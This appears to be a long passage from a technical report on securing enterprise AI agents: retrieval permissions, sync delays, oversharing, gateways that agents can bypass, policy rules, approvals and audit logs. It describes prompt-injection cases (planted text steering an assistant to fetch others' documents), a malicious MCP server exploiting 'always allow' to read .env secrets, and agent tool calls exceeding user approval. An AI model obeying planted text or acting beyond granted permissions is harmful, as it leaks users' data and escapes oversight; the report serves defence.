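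A request can also lack the user's identity. In two 2025 preview versions of Azure AI Search, an application that sent its own credential but no user token got back every document. A developer who forgot to include the token could therefore have shown the whole index to every user. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, so such requests no longer return protected documents.

The retailer can test for all of these mistakes by searching from an account that should have access to almost nothing.

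### Filtering after the search

The simplest way to apply ACLs is to search the whole index, take the ten best passages and remove the ones the user can't read. The result is often useless. Suppose a clerk may read 5% of the documents and, for simplicity, each result has the same 5% chance of being readable, whatever its rank. The expected number left is

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

and the chance that none is left is

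0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about 60% of her searches return nothing, even when the index contains a good answer further down. The software can fetch more results before filtering, but it would need 90 to bring the chance of an empty answer below 1%, and 200 to leave ten passages on average.

Real searches don't fit the assumption exactly. A clerk would do better than this on most of her searches, because they are about deliveries and she can probably read most of the documents about those. She would do worse if she asked about a planned reorganisation, because she probably can't read the best matches.

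If a company filters passages after retrieving them, it has to finish before they reach the model. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal blog post, says prompting can't reliably keep a forbidden passage out of the answer once the model has it. A filter on the finished answer could miss a paraphrase.

### Filtering before or during the search

The alternative is to restrict the search to passages the user may read, so all ten results are usable. This can make the search slower or less accurate.

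Most RAG systems turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the vectors closest to the question's. Comparing the question with millions of vectors takes too long, so large indexes often link each vector to its near neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. It occasionally misses a good passage because it skips most of the index.

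A strict permission filter makes it harder to search by following links between passages. If the clerk can't read 95% of the passages and the search doesn't follow links through them, it can stop before it reaches the best passage she may read. If it follows those links but leaves the restricted passages out of the results, it has to visit many more passages. A company could instead build an index for each group, but a document open to four groups would then need four copies, and an employee in six groups would need six searches.

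Microsoft claims that filtering inside the search is faster than trimming a larger set of results afterwards, especially with many queries, but gives no figures. A company can measure the search's accuracy itself with a sample of users and questions. It compares each question with every passage the user may read to find the ten best matches, then counts how many of those the normal search found.

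The retailer may be small enough to avoid this problem. A user with access to 5% of its 50,000 passages can read 2,500, and a computer can compare a question with all of them in a moment. The trade-off matters more to a company with 100 million passages, where 5% is five million.

### Checking with the source

A filter in the index can make mistakes if its copy of the ACLs is wrong or out of date. Amazon's Managed Knowledge Base, generally available since June 2026, therefore adds a second check for SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence. It first filters documents using the copied ACLs, then checks with the source that the user can still open each one before returning it. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026) describes the same two checks in Quick.

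The live check catches any access a buyer has lost since the last synchronisation, but it can't restore a document that the first filter has already dropped. A buyer who has just gained access therefore has to wait for the next synchronisation. For security, this delay is better than showing documents to someone whose access has been removed.

Amazon's service withholds a document if the source doesn't respond to a live permission check in time. Users may get fewer results when SharePoint is slow, but an outage doesn't give them access to restricted files. The service doesn't run live checks for S3 or custom sources, because the customer supplies those ACLs and there is no other system to check them against.

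AWS says this permission filtering is "not a security boundary". The service filters by whatever email address the application sends, without authenticating the user. That address has to come from the employee's login, just as the customer number in the refund rule comes from a signed token. If the model could set the address as a tool argument, an attacker could plant text that makes it request the finance director's documents.

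A company can also leave the documents where they are and search the source directly. Microsoft calls connectors that do this federated connectors, and its *Connectors overview* recommends them for live or sensitive data. They were still in early preview and were read-only. For companies that need SharePoint's full permission rules in Azure AI Search, Microsoft also recommends querying SharePoint remotely instead of indexing it.

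Live queries avoid outdated ACLs because they don't rely on a stored copy. But the assistant then depends on each source's own search function, which may be slow or poor, and somebody has to decide how to rank a SharePoint result against one from Salesforce. I would expect a company with 15 sources to query HR and finance live and index everything else.

### Access that outlasts its removal

Suppose a connector synchronises permissions at midnight every day, and a manager removes a buyer's access to a contract at 1 a.m. Without a live permission check, the buyer can still retrieve the contract through the assistant until the next midnight, 23 hours later. If removals happen at random times of day, the average delay is 12 hours.

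When an employee leaves, disabling their login stops their searches immediately, so the delay mostly affects people who stay. It also matters when someone makes a mistake, such as saving a salary spreadsheet in an open folder just before midnight. Even if they move it an hour later, the index can keep serving the old copy all day.

Synchronising more often doesn't always help, because many connectors do an occasional full crawl and lighter, incremental ones in between. By default, Microsoft's ServiceNow connector does a full crawl daily and an incremental one every 15 minutes. The incremental crawl picks up a changed article and its own permissions, but changes to group membership or to the permissions of a whole knowledge base have to wait up to a day for the next full crawl.

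Google's Gemini Enterprise similarly separates full from incremental synchronisation. Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* states that administrators can schedule full synchronisations at intervals from three hours to three days. At the three-day interval, the 23 hours in the example become 71. According to an older copy of Google Cloud's documentation, incremental synchronisation leaves out identity data and deletions.

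Microsoft has been shortening the delay. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) lists more frequent permission updates for Copilot connectors as launched in 2026. Administrators still need to check each connector because the exceptions above remain in the ServiceNow instructions.

Azure AI Search does not pick up some permission changes automatically. Its SharePoint indexer detects permission changes on files that have their own permissions, but not on folders whose files inherit from them. For Data Lake Storage, Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* warns that the index keeps using old permissions on existing files until someone triggers a refresh. People usually change permissions on folders because it is quicker, so the retailer should schedule permission refreshes rather than rely on someone remembering to trigger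 them.

### The platforms compared

Azure's built-in copying of ACLs was still in preview in the version dated May 2026. Amazon's Managed Knowledge Base is in general release with six connectors, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base is now generally available* (2026). Barking Iguana reports that Kendra, AWS's older enterprise search service, closed to new customers in July 2026. Google's connectors copy ACLs from systems including SharePoint, Jira and ServiceNow, according to Google Cloud's *Architecting Gemini Enterprise for Regulated Industries*. Google Cloud explains that a company that writes its own connector has to supply the permissions itself.

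| Service | Sources with ACL support | How permissions update | If an ACL or identity is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search | SharePoint and Data Lake Storage in preview; developers can supply ACLs for others | Some SharePoint changes at each run; inherited and Data Lake changes need a refresh | No user token: only public documents |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot connectors | Many business systems, including ServiceNow | Varies; ServiceNow has a daily full crawl and partial updates every 15 minutes | Each item needs an entry, which can be "Everyone" |
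| Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base | SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive, Confluence, S3 and custom sources, but not crawled websites | At each synchronisation, plus a live check for the first four | If the check fails, it withholds the document |
| Amazon Quick | Includes Google Drive and S3 | Live check for Google Drive; reindexing for S3 | It doesn't index S3 files without an entry |
| Google Gemini Enterprise | Includes SharePoint, Jira and ServiceNow | Full synchronisation every three hours to three days | Administrators must choose access control when they create the data store |

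### Deleted files, summaries and caches

A deleted contract can also stay in the index. Incremental crawls by Microsoft's connector for Dynamics 365, its customer database, don't process deletions, so the contract's passages remain until the next full crawl. Microsoft advises administrators to crawl at intervals of less than 14 days to detect deletions sooner.

Text that the assistant produces is harder to find and remove. Suppose a buyer asks for a summary of the contract and a finance report. Only people who may read both should be able to read the summary:

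readers(summary) = readers(contract) ∩ readers(report)

If 12 people can open a contract, 20 can open a report and 3 can open both, a summary of the two documents should have three readers. But if a buyer saves the summary on a team site with 200 members, it inherits the site's access control list (ACL). The connector then indexes it as an ordinary new document, and removing someone's access to the contract doesn't change who can open the summary.

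A cache can leak in the same way. To save money, a developer might store answers and reuse them when somebody asks the same question. If the cache matches on the question alone, the clerk can receive an answer written from the finance director's documents. The cache must also check what each user may currently read, and the developer should discard an answer when permissions on any of its sources change.

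Chat histories also hold copies. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* explains that Copilot's activity history includes prompts, responses and citations, and that administrators can set how long to keep them. Deleting them quickly reduces the number of old copies but also destroys evidence investigators might need. The retailer can at least record which documents each stored summary came from, so that it can find the summary when a source is deleted or restricted.

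### When the ACL is correct but too wide

An assistant can reveal too much even when every copy of an ACL is accurate. Suppose a manager shared a folder with the whole company to distribute a holiday calendar, and somebody later saved a salary spreadsheet there. All 2,000 employees can open the spreadsheet. Access that is formally correct but wider than anybody intended is called oversharing.

A salary spreadsheet shared too widely may do little harm for years, because employees don't know it is there and would have to find the right site and folder, then recognise the file name. With an assistant, an employee can ask what buyers earn, and search finds the spreadsheet by its meaning. The assistant can also combine it with a staff list from another system. Every permission check succeeds, and the log records an authorised read. An outsider can trigger the same search by planting text that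 the employee's assistant reads.

Copilot connectors have a setting that makes everything from a source visible to the whole company. Microsoft warns that choosing it by mistake can expose sensitive content, but the warning includes no figures on how often this happens.

Before launching an agent, a company can measure oversharing by comparing who can open each sensitive file with who should be able to. If six employees need the salary spreadsheet and 2,000 can open it, 1,994 have access they don't need. Testers can also use an ordinary clerk's account to ask the agent about salaries, redundancies and passwords, and repeat the questions whenever somebody adds a connector.

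Fixing faulty permissions takes longer than finding them, because some of those 1,994 people still need the holiday calendar and only the folder's owner may know who uses which files. Until the permissions are fixed, the retailer can leave the whole site out of the index. The assistant then won't find the spreadsheet for employees, though they can still open it if they know where it is.

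## Running the controls across many teams and clouds

Even if the retailer fixes its document permissions and puts its support agent behind a gateway, it can still have agents that nobody checks. Its merchandising team builds agents on Google Cloud, its developers run coding assistants on their laptops, and its help-desk supplier has just switched on an agent. None of these has to use the support agent's gateway, which checks only the calls that pass through it.

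### Routes that miss the gateway

Calls can miss the gateway in at least four ways.

- A developer starts a tool server on her laptop to connect a coding assistant to the order database. The assistant and the server exchange messages inside the laptop, so no company gateway handles them.
- An agent's code calls the payment system's web interface directly, perhaps because somebody wrote it before the gateway existed.
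- An agent uses a tool built into its platform, such as a file search, and the platform makes the call from its own servers.
- An agent inside purchased software, such as the help desk, reads tickets that the supplier already stores.

Even a platform's own gateway can leave out many of the platform's tools. According to Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)*, the gateway for Foundry covers only new MCP tools created in the Foundry portal without managed OAuth, a ready-made sign-in option. It doesn't cover Foundry's SharePoint tool, MCP tools that developers define in code, or tools described in OpenAPI, a common format for web interfaces. Tools created before the company connected the gateway keep calling their servers directly until somebody re-creates them. The gateway is on by default for new projects, but administrators have to add existing projects by hand. The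 oldest tools, which probably had the least review, are therefore the most likely to bypass the gateway.

Google's gateway supports only certain runtime platforms, and Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* tells developers to name the gateway in each agent's deployment settings. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Agent Gateway connectivity*, all outgoing traffic is blocked by default, so an agent deployed without the setting should fail rather than run unchecked. The retailer can confirm this by deploying a test agent without the setting. The gateway is still in limited preview for agents in Kubernetes clusters outside Google Cloud.

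### Closing the routes

A company can block a route with network rules, make it useless by withholding credentials, or at least detect its use.

| Route | Network rules | Credentials | Discovery | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local tool server | Stop laptops reaching production databases | Keep production keys off laptops | Look for tool servers running on laptops | The developer's own login still opens whatever she may open |
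| Direct call from code | Let the agent connect only to the gateway | Have the payment system accept only the gateway's credential | Search code for the payment system's address | Code that the team runs somewhere else |
| Built-in platform tool | Little effect, because the platform makes the call | Narrow the identity that the tool uses | List the tools enabled in each project | Only the platform and the source system can check arguments |
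| Agent in purchased software | Little effect on data the supplier holds | Refuse it tokens for other systems | Review which outside applications have access | It can misuse any data its own product stores |

Withholding credentials is the most useful of these against direct calls, because the agent's code can't use the payment system without a credential, even if it can reach it. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026) recommends that the gateway add the credential when it makes the call, so the agent has no key to leak. An attacker who controls the agent can still ask the gateway to use the key, so the gateway needs its rules as well. Withholding credentials also doesn't stop someone from sending data from a laptop to an outside server that requires no credential.

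Discovery finds servers that the other two miss. Microsoft wants to combine signals from laptops, code repositories, programming tools, gateways and low-code platforms into one catalogue of its internal MCP servers. In its "ideal state", software would detect an unknown server, notify the likely owner and block direct calls until the server passes a review. Even with its resources, Microsoft says it is still working towards this.

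For customers that can't use Agent 365 at scale, Microsoft suggests treating Entra Agent ID as the authoritative list of agents and owners. This helps only with agents that have an identity there. It doesn't help with a script that runs under an employee's own login, because the script looks like the employee.

### One hundred thousand pairs

Suppose the retailer ends up with 200 agents and 500 tools. That makes

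200 × 500 = 100,000

possible pairs of agent and tool. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year, and would then have to start again because the tools had changed.

AgentCore refuses any call that no rule permits, so the retailer needs rules only for the pairs it wants to allow. If each agent needs ten tools, there are 2,000 such pairs, which at one rule each exceeds the limit of 1,000 policies per engine given in AWS's *Limitations*. The retailer would reach the 200 KB limit on all the policies for one resource even sooner. The refund rule for the kettle is about 400 characters long with a full gateway name, and roughly 500 rules of that size would total 200 KB. The schema that AWS generates from the tool definitions must also stay under 400 KB, an average of 800 bytes each for 500 tools. AWS suggests splitting the gateways between several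 engines or removing unused tools.

Rules are easier to write for groups. The retailer could sort its tools into eight classes, such as "reads product data", "reads customer records" and "pays money out", and its agents into 12 groups by the job they do. That gives 96 combinations to decide on, and most of the decisions are obvious. Cedar rules can name several tools at once, so a script can generate the rules from the labels in the tool registry.

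User attributes further reduce the number of rules. The retailer can write a single sales-report rule that compares the region in the manager's token with the region in the call, where it might otherwise need 20 versions for its 20 regional managers.

In Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026), the level of governance depends on which product employees use to build an agent. Staff in any role can use SharePoint and a simple agent builder, whose agents only retrieve information and get "light governance". The full version of Copilot Studio, whose agents can complete tasks, and Foundry, which is for developers, get "advanced governance". Light governance seems reasonable for an agent that can't change anything, provided that somebody has dealt with oversharing, because a retrieval agent can still show employees sensitive files that were shared too widely, such as a salary spreadsheet.

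### Wrong labels and changed tools

A mistake under a class rule can affect more agents than a mistake under a rule for one agent. Suppose a reviewer labels `export_orders` as a tool that reads customer records, without noticing that it can also upload the exported file to any address in the call. If 60 agents may use that class, all 60 can send customer data to any address.

Labels that are too strict tend to get fixed because somebody's agent stops working and they complain, whereas nobody complains about labels that are too loose. New tools should therefore start in the strictest class, and reviewers should spend most of their time on labels that grant access. User attributes can go wrong in the same way, since a manager who moves to another region rarely reports that she can still read the old region's sales data.

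Changing a tool can break a rule even if nobody edits the rule. If the payments team renames `process_refund` to `issue_refund` and the registry carries the label over, the class rule permits the renamed tool, but a forbid rule that names `process_refund`, such as the one for accounts under review, no longer applies to it. AWS's validation would flag the missing tool only when the team next edited the rule, which might be months later. The retailer should rerun the validation whenever a tool definition changes.

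Validation can't detect a change in what an argument means. If an outside payment service starts to read `amount` in pounds instead of pence, a limit of 10,000 becomes £10,000 instead of £100. The argument is still a whole number with the same name, so the rule still passes validation.

A gateway can also hold an outdated list of tools. According to an AWS management tool description reproduced by PolicyLayer, administrators must synchronise the gateway when an outside server changes its tools independently, which can take several minutes. The delay gives the registry a chance to compare hashes before the gateway adopts the changes, but calls may fail in the meantime.

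### The same refund rule on another cloud

If the merchandising team's Google agents also issue refunds, the £100 limit has to exist on both clouds, and on Azure if another team builds there.

| | AWS AgentCore | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to put the limit | A Cedar rule at the gateway | An authorisation service attached to the gateway | An API Management policy or the refund service |
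| If nobody has written a rule | The gateway refuses the call | The gateway refuses the call | The call appears to go through |
| Trial mode | Log-only | Audit mode | The gateway's instructions don't describe one |

The difference in the second row is the most dangerous. Microsoft's instructions for the Foundry gateway start with a working tool and add restrictions, written in XML in the Azure portal. An administrator used to AWS may wrongly assume that a new tool stays blocked until she permits it. Microsoft's sample policies limit call rates, network addresses and headers, but none checks the amount of a refund.

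Sample code also needs careful reading. Microsoft describes one sample as limiting the calls "a project or user" can make in a minute, but the code counts calls by network address. If calls from 200 agents leave the company's network through one address, the agents share an allowance of 60 calls a minute.

Small differences between the languages matter too. Cedar matches text with only a `*` wildcard and doesn't support regular expressions. If someone translates a rule allowing mail to staff addresses as `*retailer.example`, without the @ sign, it will also permit mail to `notretailer.example`.

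The retailer can keep one list of test calls with the expected decisions and run it on every cloud, even though it can't make the languages identical. For refunds, the list might include requests for £99.99, £100.00 and £100.01, a request on another customer's order, and a call with no customer number. Running these tests lets the retailer find disagreements between clouds before an attacker or a customer does.

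The rule also needs an owner. Microsoft is previewing an AI gateway tier for Azure. InfoQ (2026) describes an arrangement in which a central platform group publishes approved tools and controls the guardrails, while application teams build without consulting it on every change. Architects liked the consolidation but asked where the governance boundary lies. At the retailer, I would let the payments team set the limit and make the platform team responsible for translating and testing it.

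### A missing permission that stops every call

The checking system needs its own permissions. An AgentCore gateway runs under an AWS role, and AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* lists three permissions the role must have to use a policy engine. One lets the gateway evaluate a call, another lets it list the tools a caller may use, and `GetPolicyEngine` lets it read the engine's configuration.

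If an administrator attaches an engine to an existing gateway whose role lacks these permissions, the gateway returns an `InternalServerException` and rejects every tool call, even those that a rule permits. Gateways created with AgentCore's command-line tool don't get the permissions, and attaching an engine through the AWS console may not add them. Rules that depend on earlier events in a session require another permission, and calls fail if somebody turns those rules on without it.

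Refusing everything is the safe way to fail, but it stops customers from getting refunds, and an engineer under pressure may detach the engine to restore service. The retailer should decide beforehand who may detach it and which tools must stay off while it is detached.

In log-only mode, where the engine records decisions without blocking anything, a missing `GetPolicyEngine` permission causes no clear error, and the problem appears only when the company starts enforcing the rules. An empty list of refusals may therefore mean that the rules are fine or that nothing is evaluating them. To tell the difference, the retailer can send a test refund of £101 to a dummy account every hour and check that the log marks it for refusal.

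### Turning the rules on in stages

Switching on a default refusal for 200 agents in one day would break many of them. A more cautious rollout could go as follows.

1. List the agents, tools, owners, credentials and routes, including routes that miss the gateway. Give each tool a class.
2. Send traffic through the gateway in log-only mode, and confirm with the £101 test that the engine is evaluating calls.
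3. Review the calls that the rules would have refused, and correct the rules or the agents.
4. Enforce the rules for high-impact writes, such as refunds, deletions, permission changes and email to outsiders.
5. Extend enforcement to other writes and then to reads, starting with sensitive data.
6. Review the permissions every quarter and remove the ones that nobody uses.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends the log-only stage, the quarterly review and an alarm for sudden rises in refusals. On Google Cloud, administrators can collect the log-only results of several controls into a "would have been blocked" report. A command in Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* sets the enforcement mode for a single AgentCore policy, so the retailer should be able to start by enforcing its refund rule while keeping other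 rules in log-only mode.

The review in step 3 is less work than it may seem, because one missing or incorrect rule can cause many refusals. For example, a gateway might log 200,000 calls in four weeks and mark 3,000 for refusal. Of these, 2,400 come from a returns agent that has no rule, and 500 are refunds of exactly £100 that a rule excludes by mistake. Adding the missing rule and correcting the other resolves these 2,900. Another 85 are refunds above the limit that should have gone to a person. The remaining 15 have no obvious explanation and need investigating.

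A four-week log-only trial in spring will miss the January returns rush and the year-end accounts. Because the trial refuses nothing, it also can't show how an agent responds to a refusal, and the agent may respond by trying another tool. Most importantly, a log-only rule doesn't prevent any harm. If the retailer already knows that its agent can refund any amount, it should enforce a generous limit immediately and use the trial to find the right one.

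### What to measure

| Measure | How to get it | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| False denials | Legitimate calls refused ÷ all legitimate calls | 40 of 20,000, or 0.2% |
| Uncovered calls | Agent calls in the refund service's log with no matching gateway decision | 600 of 12,000, or 5% |
| Delay | Time the check adds to the slowest 1% of calls, as well as the typical one | 20 ms typical, 300 ms for the slowest 1% |
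| Exceptions | Temporary permissions in force, and how many have passed their end date | 35 in force, 9 overdue |
| Time to revoke access | Remove a test user's access and keep trying until every route fails | 5 minutes for orders, 23 hours for documents |

A false-denial rate of 0.2% sounds negligible, but an agent may need five calls to finish a task. If the errors are independent, about 1% of tasks will run into one:

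1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 0.01

The count of uncovered calls is probably the most informative number in the table, because a gateway's log can't show calls that bypass it. The count is still an underestimate, since some systems keep no usable log and an agent that runs under an employee's login won't appear as an agent.

The time to revoke access depends on the slowest route, which here is the search index, because it copies permissions nightly. An average across all routes would hide this delay.

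### Asking a person to approve

AWS recommends that the workflow pause for a person's approval before payments, deletions and outgoing email, with a time limit and a backup approver in case the first doesn't respond. An approver can catch an unusual refund that satisfies every rule, but how often this happens depends on how many requests they have to read.

Say the retailer makes 3,000 refunds a day and 5% of them are above £100. That is 150 approvals, or five hours' work at two minutes each. If one in 1,000 of those requests is fraudulent, approvers will see about one a week, and someone who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time. The retailer can check whether approvers are still reading the requests by mixing in a few fake ones that they should reject.

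Many products let users stop repeated approval prompts by granting permanent approval. Ox Security tested this option in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Haiku 3.5 model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a malicious MCP server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and received them without another prompt. In Ox's summary, Anthropic replied that "always allow" is documented to work this way, and that the model's detection of malicious content is a best-effort measure, not a security boundary.

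Anthropic's answer is consistent, because the user did approve the tool permanently. But the request she saw was for one harmless file, and few people would realise that approving it also let the tool read their passwords. Haiku 3.5 is an old model, and a newer one might refuse the second request. That refusal would again depend on the model's judgement, and the permission would still cover both files.

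*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower kind of permanent approval. Its system, ConLeash, describes each call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. For example, if a user permanently allows searches in one project folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new prompt.

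Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary buttons for allowing a tool once, always or never. In a questionnaire beforehand, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of them. Six of the tasks compared the two interfaces. Each person did three with each, and the researchers varied the order and the assignment of tasks.

Participants chose a permanent approval in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons, so they were more willing to grant lasting permission when it was limited. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls without asking because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. In three more tasks, participants wrote rules in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to others, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. One of the three failures was "don't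 touch my photos", which was too vague for ConLeash to translate.

The study is small, and the participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn. The low rate for the ordinary buttons is also odd, given that 13 of the 16 participants admitted to dismissing prompts with "always allow". People may well be more careful when researchers are watching, so the gap could be smaller or reversed in everyday work.

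The researchers also replayed 50 real coding sessions from six developers at two companies. They judged that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls in those sessions went beyond what the user had approved.

| Method | Calls detected beyond the user's approval |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool or server | 0 of 291 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges the risk | 6 of 291 |
| ConLeash | 278 of 291 |

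The zero follows from the design, since users aren't asked again after they give permanent approval. Auto mode looks for operations that are dangerous in themselves, and Li and colleagues accept that it wasn't built to track what a user had approved. They also labelled the calls using ConLeash's definition of a boundary, which favours ConLeash. The 291 calls make up a fifth of the total, and many may have been harmless, so a developer could still face a lot of prompts.

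ConLeash's headline figure of 8.2 milliseconds per call covers only its fixed rules. A language model must first describe the call, which takes 4.69 seconds unless the system has already stored the answer. ConLeash does not claim to handle malicious servers like Ox's. Limiting access to one folder would probably still have triggered a prompt for the `.env` file, as long as the model described the request correctly.

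The retailer can use the same idea without a model, because its refund calls have a fixed form. A supervisor could approve "refunds of up to £150 for this recalled kettle until Friday", and the gateway could turn that into a rule with an end date. She would make one decision with the recall notice in front of her instead of working through a queue of 200 requests.

### Joining the logs

When a customer disputes a refund, the evidence is in several systems. Surapani and colleagues say a record of one call should include the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the scope of the permission, and the source of the content that led to it. No single log at the retailer holds all of that, so the logs have to share identifiers. For the cracked kettle, they might look like this.

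| Log | What it records | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | Customer 4417 logs in | Token T81 |
| Orchestrator | The passages the model received and the refund it requested | Token T81, conversation C204, call R9 |
| Gateway | The arguments, the rule that matched and the decision to allow | Call R9 |
| Refund service | The check on the order and the instruction to pay £34.99 | Call R9, payment P55 |
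| Payment company | £34.99 paid to the card | Payment P55 |

An investigator who starts with payment P55 finds call R9 in the refund service's log. The investigator can then use R9 to find the gateway's decision and the orchestrator's record of the conversation, and T81 to find the customer. If a person approved the call, the approval should include R9 and a hash of the arguments, so that the investigator can confirm the refund service ran the call the person read.

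Software has to create these identifiers, because a model could copy an old one or take a false one from planted text. The identifiers also have to be preserved along the whole request path. Microsoft's sample policy for the Foundry gateway writes a new correlation ID into each request and overwrites any ID already in that field. An orchestrator's ID in that field would be lost unless the gateway logged both. The Foundry gateway doesn't log tool traces, so Microsoft directs administrators to the API Management logs for the traffic and to the tool server's own logs for the details.

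Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match records by customer, amount and time. This works for an unusual refund of £34.99 on a quiet morning, but fails when six customers return the same kettle in the same minute, or when one cloud's records expire after 30 days and the dispute arrives after 60.

The joined logs contain customers' complaints and perhaps confidential documents, so attackers may target them too. The retailer could keep identifiers and decisions in a log that many engineers can read, and the full text in a store that only investigators can open. Investigators can see from the full text which passages the model had received when it requested the refund, but not which of them caused the request.

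### What companies report about their own agents

Microsoft has published more than most companies about how it governs its own agents. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that the company has hundreds of thousands of agents, built on its own platforms and other companies'.

Microsoft already follows some of the practices it describes. Its internal software prompts for approval by default before an agent writes, deletes or changes settings. Each server has an owner, a declared purpose and an approval record, and a change to its description triggers a new review. Staff can cut off a server at the agent or at the gateway, or block only its writes.

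Other parts of Microsoft's account are recommendations or plans, mixed in with finished work. Microsoft "recommends" that remote servers sit behind its gateway. It says in one place that every tool call carries a correlation ID from end to end, but in another that it is "working toward" logging calls that way. It also reports that unapproved servers are declining and that staff resolve incidents faster, but it gives no numbers for either, and it sells the products involved. The account is good evidence that a large company finds these controls worth building, but weak evidence of how much harm they prevent.

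Surveys from security suppliers need at least as much caution. Snowflake cites Atlassian's report, from an earnings call, that MCP calls to its products rose 400% in a quarter, and adds, without giving a figure, that agent access is entirely ungoverned in most organisations. TechRepublic's *The MCP Disclosure Is the AI Era's 'Open Redirect' Moment* cites a report by Kiteworks, a data-security company, in which 54% of boards were not engaged with AI governance and their organisations trailed by 26 to 28 points on every measure of AI control. Organisations with inattentive boards may also have smaller budgets and older systems, so these figures don't show that a more attentive board would close the gap.
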